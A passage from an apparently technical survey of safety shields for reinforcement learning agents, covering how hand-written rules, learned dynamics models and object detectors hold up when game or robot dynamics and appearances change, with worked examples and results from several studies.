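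Kenton and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the delay between a mistake and the fall it causes. In the grids, the agent falls into lava exactly one step after the wrong action. In CoinRun, it cannot change course in mid-air, so a bad jump lands it in lava several steps later. A further test, which used the ensemble's estimates and how much they varied to predict falls, supports this explanation. Predicting a fall one step ahead was much easier than predicting one within ten steps.

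A jump in CoinRun resembles a move in game B without a brake. In the lava grids, the hand-written rule "do not step onto lava" would be exact on every level, because the agent only has to foresee one step. A rule for CoinRun would have to include how far a jump carries the agent. The experiment is only suggestive evidence for this, because the blocker was learned rather than written by hand, and the dynamics stayed the same across all levels of each game. The two games also differed in learning algorithm and size, either of which could have affected the results.

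### Games that change one element at a time

To find out which part of a rule fails, a researcher needs versions of a game that differ in one respect. The built-in modes and difficulty settings of Atari games provide some. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) counts 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across 48 games. In Freeway, the difficulty setting changes only whether a collision sends the chicken down one lane or back to the start. The modes change the traffic.

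Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN agents on the default mode of Freeway and tested them in other modes without further training. In a mode where vehicles switch between two speeds, the agents scored 15.8 points, compared with 29.9 for agents trained in that mode. In another mode, with faster and more numerous vehicles and some buses, they scored 0.2 points, and even agents trained in that mode scored only 4.8. Because this mode changes the speed, number and appearance of the vehicles at once, the result does not show which change lowered the scores.

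*HackAtari*, which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues released in 2024, allows finer control. The games' source code is not public, so the software overwrites particular memory cells while a game runs. In Freeway, different cells control the cars' colours and movement, so a researcher can change one without affecting the other, for example by making all the cars black or giving them all the same speed. Other variations add a slight drift to the ball in Breakout or a weak downward pull in Seaquest. The pull would be a good test for the shield that makes the submarine surface before its oxygen runs out. If the shield's model is based on the normal speed of ascent, the submarine may start to rise too late.

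For the Freeway rule "do not go up when a car is directly above", the variations put different parts at risk.

| Variation of Freeway | What changes | Likely effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cars of one colour | Appearance | A pixel detector may miss the cars, but the assumption about movement is unaffected |
| Cars of equal speed | Dynamics | The detector still works, but the rule may block the wrong moves |
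| Stopped cars | Dynamics | The test for a car directly above becomes exact |
| Higher difficulty | Result of a collision | None, although each missed collision costs the agent more |

So far, researchers have used these variations mainly to test learned policies. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents that scored 31.4 points in the original Freeway. The agents' score fell to 24.6 when all cars had the same colour and to 20.4 when all cars had the same speed. A small group of human players, who had also practised only on the original, scored clearly higher with same-colour cars and slightly higher with same-speed cars than in the original.

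By 2025, HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of agents, mostly on variations meant to make the games easier. People's scores rose on 13 of 15 such variations. IMPALA, the learning algorithm that kept the highest scores overall, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

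Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw image. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still lowered their scores sharply. The most robust agents used decision trees and lost less than 30 percent of their score in 9 of the 15 variations. Hand-written rules about the relations between objects may show the same pattern, because a reliable list of objects identifies a car but does not include its speed. The experiments cannot confirm this, because they measured the scores of learned policies and did not count safety violations.

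A brief literature search found no study that keeps one set of hand-written rules fixed and changes only the dynamics, though one may exist. In the closest work, Jin and colleagues kept a simple stopping shield but changed the layout, while Kwon and colleagues changed gravity, mass and friction but used a shield that adapts to such changes. The main experiments by Kwon and colleagues compare their shield with other learning algorithms rather than with a shield that keeps the old dynamics.

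The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could take the rules that Nikonova and colleagues wrote for Freeway, give the layer the true positions of the cars to rule out detector errors, and vary only the speeds, recording the collisions that the rules miss and the safe moves that they block at each speed. The same set-up could test a shield that looks ahead in the emulator. HackAtari makes some of its changes by overwriting the game's memory from outside at every step, so a shield that simulated future moves without those changes would be using the original game's dynamics. Comparing its violations with those of a shield that included the changes would measure the harm done by the outdated model.

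## Shields for unknown or changing dynamics

A shield needs a model of the dynamics, but for many environments nobody has written one, and a model of one game may be wrong for the next. Several methods keep the written rule and learn the model from data, or correct the model when its predictions turn out to be wrong. The agent may then have to act before there is enough data to tell which actions are dangerous. The methods differ in how large a change in dynamics they can handle, and in what protects the agent while they learn about the change.

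### Learning a model from the agent's own experience

Waga, Castellano and colleagues introduced dynamic shielding in 2022 for black-box environments, whose workings the designer cannot inspect. While the agent trains, a program records the agent's actions and their results, and builds an automaton that reproduces the recorded sequences. The program computes a shield from this automaton and the outcome rule, and updates the automaton and the shield as the agent gains experience.

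A shield of this kind can't prevent every accident. In the corridor with ice in cells 3 and 4 and lava in cell 5, suppose the program starts with no data and allows any action that has not yet led to lava. The agent walks onto the ice, chooses "right" each time and slides into the lava. The program has no record of what "left" does, so the shield lets the agent back onto the ice to try it. The agent has to fall into the lava at least twice before the records show that neither action helps in cell 4. Blocking every untried action would prevent these accidents, but the agent could never move.

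In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli applied "approximate shielding" to Atari games. Their agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts how the game will continue. The shield simulates possible futures in this model, and a more cautious policy takes over if the estimated chance of a violation is too high. Unlike the bounded-prescience shield, it doesn't need an emulator that can run ahead and then return to the current state. But simulating more futures does not correct errors in the model. If the network was trained only on slow traffic, the cars are likely to be slow in all the simulated futures.

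Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) write in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* that methods which learn the dynamics typically regain strong guarantees only once the learned model has converged. Other researchers have therefore limited what can be unknown. Pranger and colleagues (2021) fixed the list of possible transitions and updated only their probabilities. Feng and colleagues (2025) fixed the structure of a safety proof and let only certain parameters vary within known bounds.

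### One shield for a whole set of models

A model estimated from few samples can omit a danger. Suppose an action has a 10 percent chance of making the agent slip, and a program tries it ten times. There is a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance that no slip occurs and the program estimates the risk as zero.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with a range. Their method has four steps:

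1. In a simulator, a program tries every action in every state a fixed number of times and counts the results.
2. For each transition, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range that contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − τ.
3. For each state s, it calculates β(s), an upper limit on the risk of breaking the rule if the agent acts as safely as possible and an adversary picks the worst probabilities in the intervals.
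4. During learning and use, the shield gives the agent a "violation budget" and checks every action against it.

The budget y starts at p, the accepted probability of breaking the rule in a run. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget v(s′) for each state s′ that could come next. No v(s′) may be smaller than β(s′), and the budgets must satisfy

max Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y,

where the maximum is over all probabilities P that fit the intervals. The agent can also choose at random between actions, in which case the limit applies to the average.

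This budget resolves the conflict between safety and permissiveness in the example of two rooms with one fatal action each and a limit of 0.5. If each room has a probability of exactly 0.5, the agent can reserve a budget of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, which allows the fatal action only on the left. An agent can also do the reverse, but no agent can take the fatal action in both rooms.

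Now suppose the data show only that the left room has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The shield must use the upper bound, 0.6, so the left room's budget is at most 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the agent may take the fatal action there at most 83 percent of the time. As more samples narrow the interval, this figure rises towards 100 percent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for the whole set of models. They also prove that, under some further conditions, an agent using the shield loses almost no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole set.

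These guarantees hold for the real dynamics only if every interval contains the true probability. Being 95 percent confident that they all do requires much higher confidence in each one. With 10,000 possible transitions, τ, the allowed chance of error for each interval, has to be 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. If the agent tries an action 100 times and never lands in lava, the interval for that transition still runs from 0 to 12 percent. After 1,000 tries without landing in lava, the upper end falls to 1.3 percent.

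No number of tries can prove that a transition is impossible. The designer therefore has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every real transition. If p_min is 0.1 and τ is as above, 123 tries that all end in the same state are enough to rule out any other result. But if another result has a probability of 0.01, the assumption is false and the program may miss that result.

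Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a 15-by-15 grid with bombs, and Pac-Man on a 7-by-10 map. Full Pac-Man has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for every position of Pac-Man and the ghost. The shield ignores the coins, which leaves 4,624 states. They sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. Even 1,000 samples per state would require 4.6 million simulated moves for each of Pac-Man's actions.

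With few samples, the intervals for a slippery version of Pac-Man were too wide for the program to build a shield that met the limit. Where it could build one, the agents reached the required level of safety in tests, although their rewards were low at first. With more samples, the rewards came close to those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Agents with a shield based on single estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and medium samples the shield frequently failed to keep them safe enough.

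Each safety measurement used 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, too few to verify the 5 percent limit on collisions in ordinary Pac-Man. In the slippery version, the limit was 50 percent, so a shield that let the ghost catch Pac-Man in almost half the games would have met it.

The guarantee begins only after sampling ends. It also assumes that the agent's environment has the same dynamics as the simulator, and the experiments do not change the dynamics after sampling. If a warehouse floor later becomes more slippery, the shield is guaranteed to stay sound only if the new probabilities still lie within the old intervals. Extra data makes them less likely to, because it narrows the intervals around the old dynamics. An engineer who expects the floor to change would have to widen the intervals, which would make the shield more restrictive.

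### Estimating friction and mass on the move

With Kwon and colleagues' adaptive shield, a robot infers the effect of its new mass or friction from its own movements, so nobody has to provide these values when an episode begins.

For this it uses a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

predicted next state = b₁ · g₁(s, a) + … + bₖ · gₖ(s, a).

The functions g₁ to gₖ are neural networks trained beforehand on many dynamics. They stay fixed, and the robot recalculates only the weights b₁ to bₖ so that the weighted sum best fits its recent movements. Suppose a cart's next speed depends on the push and on its present speed, so that g₁ is the push and g₂ is the speed. A push of 1 from rest produces a speed of 0.5, so b₁ is 0.5. Without a push, the speed falls from 2 to 1.8, so b₂ is 0.9. The encoder then predicts that a push of 1 at speed 2 will give a speed of 0.5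 + 1.8 = 2.3. On ice, b₂ might be 0.99, and one observation of the cart coasting would be enough to correct it. With real data, noise and more complicated movements require more observations.

The shield also needs an estimate of how far off its predictions may be. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives this error margin from past errors. With 99 past errors and a failure rate δ of 2 percent, the margin Γ is the 98th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it has at least a 98 percent chance of being within Γ. That condition fails when the dynamics change, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as new errors come in.

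If a quick distance check shows that the robot could reach a hazard in the next step, the shield filters its actions as follows:

1. The policy proposes several candidate actions.
2. The function encoder predicts the next state for each.
3. The shield calculates the predicted distance from danger and subtracts 2LΓ, where L limits how strongly a prediction error can affect this distance.
4. Actions with a positive result count as safe, and the shield picks at random among the safest of them. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest result.

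For example, suppose L = 1 and an action is predicted to leave the robot 0.10 metres from a hazard. If Γ is 0.03 metres, the result is 0.04 and the action passes. If the floor becomes slippery and the errors grow until Γ is 0.06 metres, the result is −0.02 and the same action fails, even though the rule against touching hazards hasn't changed.

The guarantee limits the average share of unsafe steps to

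δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where ε̄ is a number between 0 and 1 for the risk that remains even when the prediction errors stay within the margin. One source of this risk is a situation in which none of the candidate actions is safe. If ε̄ is 0 and δ is 2 percent, the robot may still spend 20 of every 1,000 steps in an unsafe state. If ε̄ is 0.1, the limit rises to 118 steps. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

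The theorem also assumes that the prediction errors stay within the margin at least 98 percent of the time. This assumption is least certain just after the dynamics change. On its first steps on ice, the robot still uses the weights and margin from the dry floor, and it corrects them only after making larger errors.

The researchers tested two simulated robots on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction, drawing values from 0.3 to 1.7 during training. For the final tests, they used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. They had pretrained the function encoder on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

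The full method combined the shield with a training objective that discourages actions with high long-term costs. Under the unfamiliar dynamics, it kept violations low and earned high rewards on all four tasks, balancing the two better than the six comparison algorithms did. Those algorithms received the true physical values, which the full method had to infer. Two of them, CPO and Saute, also kept violations low but earned less. The shield ran its full check on 7 to 29 percent of steps, and the method made episodes take 5 to 45 percent longer to run.

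The shield is also limited because it usually looks only one or two steps ahead, since errors accumulate in longer predictions. If the robot needs five steps to stop, the shield reacts too late even with a perfect estimate of the friction. The method also depends on earlier data, and Kwon and colleagues warn that the filter may fail if those data include few examples of extreme dynamics. They have tested it only in simulation.

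### Preparing an agent for dynamics it has not met

Another approach is to train a cautious agent in a simulator, where accidents are harmless, and use it to protect a learner in the real environment. Earlier work guaranteed safety only if the dynamics that affect safety were the same in the simulator and the real environment. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) drops this assumption.

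One approach first trains a "guide" to move around without exceeding a cost limit. The guide has no task yet, so it is rewarded for covering distance. Otherwise it could stay safe by standing still. Its actions are also disturbed during training. In one version, the simulator carries out a mixture of the guide's choice and random noise, with weights 1 − α and α. With α = 0.29, for example, 29 percent of each action is noise. A robot may steer left but end up further right than intended, much as it would on a slippery floor, so the guide has to learn to keep its distance from hazards.

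The guide then helps a "student" learn the real task. The student acts until it incurs a cost, then the guide controls the rest of the episode. The student also receives a reward for imitating the guide, and this reward counts for more when costs are above the limit.

Zubia and colleagues prove that if the guide is safe under all dynamics within a certain distance δ of the simulator's, it is also safe under all the dynamics that the real environment might have. This requires the same actions in both environments, a translation of states that preserves everything relevant to safety, and a limit on how much the possible real dynamics differ. However, an engineer can't use the theorem to work out how much noise produces a guide that is safe up to δ. The researchers say that a link between noise and δ can be shown only in specific scenarios. If δ is too large, there may be no safe guide.

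They tested the method in three environments based on Safety-Gymnasium, setting the robot's mass and friction each to eight values between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original, for 64 combinations. The table gives the guides' average cost per episode in the simulator, for the worst combination and across all 64.

| Environment | Cost limit | No noise, worst | No noise, average | α = 0.29, worst | α = 0.29, average |
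|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 316.7 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 268.6 | 95.7 | 18.1 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 536.9 | 89.3 | 859.0 | 168.2 |

The guide trained with noise stayed within the limit for every combination in the simplest environment, but in the hardest one it did worse than the guide trained without noise. The researchers trained only one batch of guides and caution against drawing conclusions about the best amount of noise.

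A safe guide also does not guarantee a safe student. Zubia and colleagues measure the percentage difference between a student's cost in its first epoch and that of a student that learns from scratch, so −100 percent means a fully safe start. In one full training run with five hazards, 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, the student with a noise-trained guide came close to −100 percent. But students that sampled their actions from a learned distribution always did worse than without a guide in at least one combination of mass and friction. With the excellent guide from the simplest environment, their cost was 19 percent lower on average than when learning from scratch, but 195 percent higher, or almost three times as high, in the worst combination. Students that chose actions deterministically, with added noise, usually did better than without a guide even in their worst combination.

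A plausible reason is that the guide takes over only after the student has entered a hazard. On a slippery floor, the student may by then be moving too fast for the guide to correct its course. The method therefore reduces the number of unsafe steps but can't prevent the first one. Letting the guide check each action before the student takes it would bring the method closer to a shield, but would require a way to predict the action's results.

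*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same move from simulation to reality with pessimistic domain randomization. Domain randomization means training in many simulators with different dynamics. The paper describes it as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour, and adds pessimism to obtain provable safety.

### Repairing the assumptions and the rule

Some changes make a rule impossible to obey, however much the agent knows about the new dynamics. Georgescu and colleagues let a program weaken the rule in such cases. Their specifications have the form "assumptions → guarantees", so the agent must satisfy the guarantees as long as the environment behaves as assumed. They write the assumptions and guarantees in GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", a part of linear temporal logic for which a program can compute shields efficiently. GR(1) also covers liveness rules,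 which require something to happen again and again.

One example is a water pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water is high, and it must be off after methane is detected, because it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the repair proceeds as follows:

1. A checker compares every observation with the assumptions. It detects high water and methane together, and the system pauses the agent.
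2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions so that they allow for what has happened. Here it can simply delete the assumption that the two never coincide.
3. A second program tests whether the agent can still satisfy all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield, and the repair is finished.
4. If not, as in the mine, the second program finds a way for the environment to force a violation. The first program uses it to weaken the guarantees until the agent can satisfy them. The pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane.
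5. The second program computes a shield from the repaired specification, and the agent continues.

After the repair, the pump stays off while methane is present. In the simulation, methane lasts for four steps on average, and at the heaviest inflow the water rises by 2 units per step, which is enough to raise it from the high-water mark of 10 to the maximum of 18. Choosing which guarantee to give up requires a judgment about risk. Georgescu and colleagues keep the methane rule because they assume that pumping in methane is highly dangerous, but the owner of a mine with people below the water line might decide differently.

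Their other test used the Atari game Seaquest. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses 1 unit of oxygen per step under water. In the test environment, the submarine uses 2 units per step once its oxygen has fallen to 48. The repaired specification allows for either rate. It keeps the rule that oxygen must never run out, but drops the requirement to keep rescuing divers in two of the depth zones.

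The loss follows from the figures in the specification. A full tank holds 64 units, the greatest depth is 92, and the submarine rises or sinks 4 units per step, so a trip to the bottom and back takes 46 steps. A full tank is enough for this trip at the old rate. At the new rate, it lasts only 16 + 24 = 40 steps, so the submarine can no longer reach the deepest divers and return.

The table shows results after the change. In the mine, "success" means complying with the repaired guarantees, and in Seaquest it means never running out of oxygen.

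| Task | Controller | Success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | DQN with the original shield | 0% | −747 |
| Mine | DQN with a shield repaired during use | 100% | −765 |
| Mine | Fixed controller built from the repaired rule | 100% | −1018 |
| Seaquest | PPO with the original shield | 0% | 0 |
| Seaquest | PPO with a shield repaired during use | 100% | 58.8 |
| Seaquest | PPO with the repaired shield from the start | 100% | 75.6 |
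| Seaquest | CPO, without a shield | 100% | 20 |

In the original Seaquest shield, a correct rule fails because the model is outdated. The oxygen rule still describes the right outcome, but the shield lets the submarine stay underwater too long. The repaired shield prevents this, although the agent also lost most of its score, with PPO's reward in Seaquest at 224.6 during training.

The result also depends on when the change happens. With 48 units of oxygen left, even a submarine at the greatest depth can still surface at the doubled rate, because the ascent takes 23 steps and uses 46 units. At the old rate, it could safely be at that depth with only 24 units left. If the rate had doubled then, the submarine would have run out of oxygen on the way up, whatever the repair program did.

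Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired guarantees are achievable and that the agent can continue from its current state. But if the submarine is already too deep, the specification is achievable only without the original oxygen rule. A repair can therefore provide the guarantees in the theorem and still permit the outcome the engineer wanted to prevent. The program records what it removed, so a person can see afterwards which requirements the agent no longer meets.

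The pause is harmless in a simulation, which waits for the program to finish, but in a real mine the water would keep rising. Georgescu and colleagues say that repairs can become slow when specifications are large or changes are frequent. The method also needs a finite set of discrete states, and it can detect only changes that contradict a written assumption. For example, it would not detect that enemy submarines had become faster if the specification mentioned only oxygen, depth and divers.

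### Safety before the new dynamics are known

The experiments differ in their tasks, the changes they test and how they define safety, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. For example, a 5 percent limit on the probability of any violation in a run is much stricter than a 5 percent limit on the share of unsafe steps, which allows 50 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Each method is still clearly limited in the changes it can handle and the protection it offers at first.

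| Method | Change that it tolerates | Safety while it learns the new dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic and approximate shielding | Potentially large, after enough new experience | No strong guarantee until the model is accurate |
| Robust shielding | Probabilities within the sampled intervals | None during sampling, which takes place in a simulator |
| Adaptive shielding | Physical changes that the function encoder can represent, tested for values from 0.15 to 2.5 | Actions are filtered, but the first predictions may be wrong |
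| Robust transfer | Changes for which the guide is still safe, tested for 0.5 to 1.5 times the mass and friction | The guide takes over after the first cost |
| GR(1) repair | Violations of written assumptions | The original rule may already be impossible to satisfy |

The approaches in all five rows depend on either some knowledge from before the change or a place where accidents do no harm. Without either, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are fatal. An engineer can at least supply one action known to be safe, such as standing still in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks or staying at the kerb in Freeway. In Freeway, the agent can then watch the traffic and estimate the cars' speeds before it crosses.

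Watching isn't enough when the agent can learn the dynamics only by acting. In the corridor that might be icy, a cautious shield keeps the agent out of cells 3 and 4, so the agent never discovers whether they are ordinary floor. The shield stays over-restrictive however long the agent explores. Someone has to test the floor in another way, for example by sliding an object across it or sending in an expendable robot. The engineer can then update the two entries in the model and leave the rule against lava unchanged.

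## Recognising what a rule speaks of in a new environment

An engineer can correct the shield's model by testing the floor of the icy corridor, but the shield also needs a detector to identify which cell contains the lava. The detector connects the words of the rule to what the agent observes. If that connection fails, the agent can walk into lava even when the rule is right and the model of the dynamics is exact.

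### How a word loses its object

Suppose an engineer writes the rule "never step on lava" for a grid world where lava is red, and uses a detector that reports every red cell as lava. The engineer then reuses both in other grid worlds with the same dynamics.

In one new environment, lava is orange. The detector reports none, so the shield lets the agent walk into the lava. The engineer has to adapt the detector to the new appearance but can leave the rule unchanged.

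In another environment, lava is still red, but smoke sometimes hides a lava cell from the detector. A more accurate detector would help, and so would a shield that is more conservative when the view is poor.

In a third environment, the red cells are harmless carpet and the black pits are dangerous. The detector finds every red cell, but the shield blocks safe paths and ignores the pits. Better image recognition can't solve this, because the picture doesn't show what a red cell does to the agent. Somebody has to supply that information, as with the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, which the agent can eat only at certain times.

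The meaning of a relation such as "close" also depends on the observations. Suppose a robot treats an obstacle as close when it is at least 50 pixels tall in the camera image. An object of height H at distance d appears f·H/d pixels tall, where f depends on the camera. With f = 100, an obstacle 1 metre tall counts as close from 2 metres away. With a wide-angle camera that has f = 50, it counts as close only from 1 metre away, and a robot that needs 1.5 metres to stop will hit it.

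### What detector errors do to a shield's guarantee

A shield can't protect the agent from a hazard that the detector doesn't report. If a detector misses 1 percent of hazards and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the detector could miss only about one hazard in 1,950. Not every miss causes an accident, since the agent may choose a safe action anyway.

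A robot usually sees a hazard in several camera frames as it approaches, but if it misses the hazard in one frame, it is often more likely to miss it in the next. If each frame had an independent 10 percent chance of a miss, the chance of missing the hazard in three frames in a row would be only 0.1 percent. But fog or an unfamiliar colour affects all three frames, so the real chance may be close to 10 percent.

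Errors can also cluster by environment. Suppose a detector recognises every hazard in 99 buildings and none in the hundredth. Its average miss rate is still 1 percent. A robot that encounters 100 hazards in one randomly chosen building now has only a 1 percent chance of missing any, but in the bad building it misses all 100. The average miss rate in familiar buildings is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate in a new one.

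One way to allow for errors is to have the detector output several possible states. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction to produce a set that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. They tested it on a simulated robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway and can go left, right or straight on.

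This caution can leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose an image could show the robot either near the left edge and turned left, where only "right" is safe, or near the right edge and turned right, where only "left" is safe. The shield then blocks every action. When Scarbro and colleagues raised the required probability above 95 percent, the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. At 95 percent, it could complete more runs than with an ordinary shield, and at higher settings it completed fewer.

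As with Kwon and colleagues' error margin, the chosen probability holds only if new data resemble the old. A shielded robot visits different positions from one that moves at random, so the shield itself can violate this condition. The researchers leave a full safety guarantee for future work.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate a range for each of the detector's error rates, and their shield assumes the worst rates within those ranges. They distinguish a change in the places an agent visits from a change in the error rates at those places. The ranges stay valid if the agent takes a different route, but may not if lava looks different.

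Their worked example has two abstract states, which could stand for floor and lava in the next cell. Beforehand, the chance of floor is between 40 and 60 percent. The detector reports "floor" for 70 to 90 percent of floor cells and for 20 to 40 percent of lava cells. If it now reports "floor", the lowest possible chance that the cell really is floor is

(0.4 · 0.7) / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.28/0.52,

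or about 54 percent. A shield that requires 50 percent certainty allows the step, and one that requires 60 percent blocks it.

Suppose that lava is darker in a new environment and the detector mistakes 60 percent of it for floor. The lowest possible chance of floor falls to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.36), or about 44 percent. The shield still calculates 54 percent, so it allows a step that its 50 percent standard should block. An engineer would need labelled images from the new environment to correct the ranges.

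### A detector trained before the agent starts

Many shields avoid these problems in experiments by reading the positions of objects from the simulator's internal state. Hunt and colleagues (2020) used images instead in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an object detector in advance and passed its results to a monitor, a program that classifies each proposed action as safe or unsafe. They derived the monitor from a model they had proved safe with a theorem prover. If the monitor classifies an action as unsafe, their system replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one.

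The detector needs little human labelling. For each environment, the researchers supplied one picture of each object that matters to safety and one of the background. A program pasted the objects onto the background at random positions and angles to make training images. Objects that matter only to the reward need no detector, because the agent learns about them from the full image.

The safety proof assumes that the detector places every relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position. It also makes the usual assumptions for a shield: the agent starts in a safe state, at least one safe action is available after any series of safe actions, and the models cover everything the relevant objects and the agent can do.

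The monitor can allow for the error ε by adding a margin. For example, a car that travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the detector can place an obstacle up to 0.5 metres too far away, the car has to brake at a measured distance of 10.5 metres. The margin does not help if the detector misses the obstacle, because the monitor then has no measured distance to check.

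Hunt and colleagues compared PPO with and without the safety layer in four simple environments. The table gives the reward and the number of violations during training.

| Environment | Violations, PPO | Violations, with monitor | Reward, PPO | Reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs and avoid Os | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
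| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, which the agent can clean up for more reward. The monitor prevented this exploit without lowering the reward.

These results show that a shield can work from images when the detector has learned to recognise the environment's own objects. The experiments did not include objects that look different. For those, an engineer would have to supply new pictures and retrain the detector, but the monitor could stay the same if the safety rule and the dynamics did.

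Some of the detector's assumptions are easy to overlook. It uses greyscale images, so it could confuse a red hazard with a green object of the same shape and brightness. It also reports only the centre of each object, because every object in these environments has a fixed size. If an obstacle's radius grew from 1 metre to 2, the detector could still locate the centre perfectly, but the monitor would place the obstacle's edge 1 metre too far away.

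### Rules in ordinary language

A person can also state a rule in ordinary language and leave a learned program to find the objects it refers to. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced a benchmark for this called HazardWorld. It has a grid version with lava, water and grass, and a robot version built on Safety Gym. Paid volunteers wrote 984 constraints for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, of three types:

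- Budgetary constraints limit how often the agent may enter certain states, such as stepping on lava at most five times.
- Relational constraints set a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps from water.
- Sequential constraints depend on earlier events, such as not walking on water after walking on grass.

Under a sequential constraint, whether an object is forbidden depends on what the agent has already done. For example, water may be allowed until the agent steps on grass, and forbidden afterwards. The water looks the same in both cases, so the detector needs a memory of earlier events as well as the current image.

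Yang and colleagues divided their agent into two parts. In the grid version, a constraint interpreter reads the text and the agent's view of the nearby cells. It produces a mask marking each visible cell as forbidden or not, and a number for how many violations the text permits. A policy network then uses both to choose actions. For sequential constraints, the interpreter also keeps a record of past states.

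The researchers trained the interpreter on the experiences of an agent that moved at random, with the correct masks as labels. They then trained the policy using the interpreter's predictions as costs. They tested the agent on new layouts, rewards and constraint texts. In the grid, for example, a key that had added 3 points now subtracted 3. The policy could adapt to the new rewards, but it received no true cost signal and the interpreter stayed fixed.

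Yang and colleagues' agent earned up to 11 times the reward of existing approaches, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. But absolute performance was low, so they write that HazardWorld "remains far from being solved". They find it especially hard when observations are complex or the task requires planning or memory.

The test shows that an interpreter can handle new wording and that the agent can use it in a new task. It is a weaker test of new rules, because the underlying constraints were the same as in training. An agent that has learned "avoid the lava" may understand "don't touch the molten rock", but the test doesn't show whether the agent would recognise a pool of acid.

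Later work reduced the need for hand-written cost functions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to predict costs from the text, without giving the agent the true costs. They found that the models can wrongly classify risky but permitted actions as violations, which makes the agent too cautious. They also set the threshold for predicting a violation at 0.4 in one environment and 0.55 in another, so an engineer may have to tune it again for each new environment.

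*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to rules about a whole sequence of events. In one example, the agent has 10 health points, loses 3 whenever it touches lava and must not die. The fourth touch is fatal, although the number four does not appear in the text.

Their "translator" learns from recorded sequences paired with descriptions of the rules they violate. One network converts the sequence into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. Training makes the two lists similar when the sequence violates the rule, so the translator predicts a violation when their similarity is above a threshold. It also assigns smaller costs to earlier actions that make a violation more likely. Agents trained on these predicted costs had up to 4 times fewer violations than agents trained on the true costs, which were given only when the rule was broken.

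Dong and colleagues then applied the translator from the HazardWorld grid, without retraining it, to LavaWall, a grid world with different hazard objects. Agents trained in LavaWall on the translator's predictions broke the rules about as rarely as agents trained there on the true costs. This is direct evidence that a learned detector can carry over to a changed environment, although both are small grids. The agents still had to learn in LavaWall and broke rules while doing so, and the researchers acknowledge that violations did not fall to zero.

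### Unfamiliar objects and pretrained vision models

Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, may already recognise objects that a safety layer has never encountered. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a safety layer on the image and language encoder of π0.5, a model for controlling robots. A user can write "avoid the milk box", and the layer replaces arm movements that it predicts will break this rule. The milk box counts as a hazard only if the text mentions it.

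The researchers put two objects in a scene and named one in the rule. In separate runs, a simple controller steered a simulated robot arm towards each object. They then repeated the test with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the layer's training.

| Task | Objects | Touched the forbidden object | Touched the allowed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a block | Familiar | 26% | 74% |
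| Grab a block | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wipe a table | Familiar | 38% | 56% |
| Wipe a table | New | 56% | 70% |

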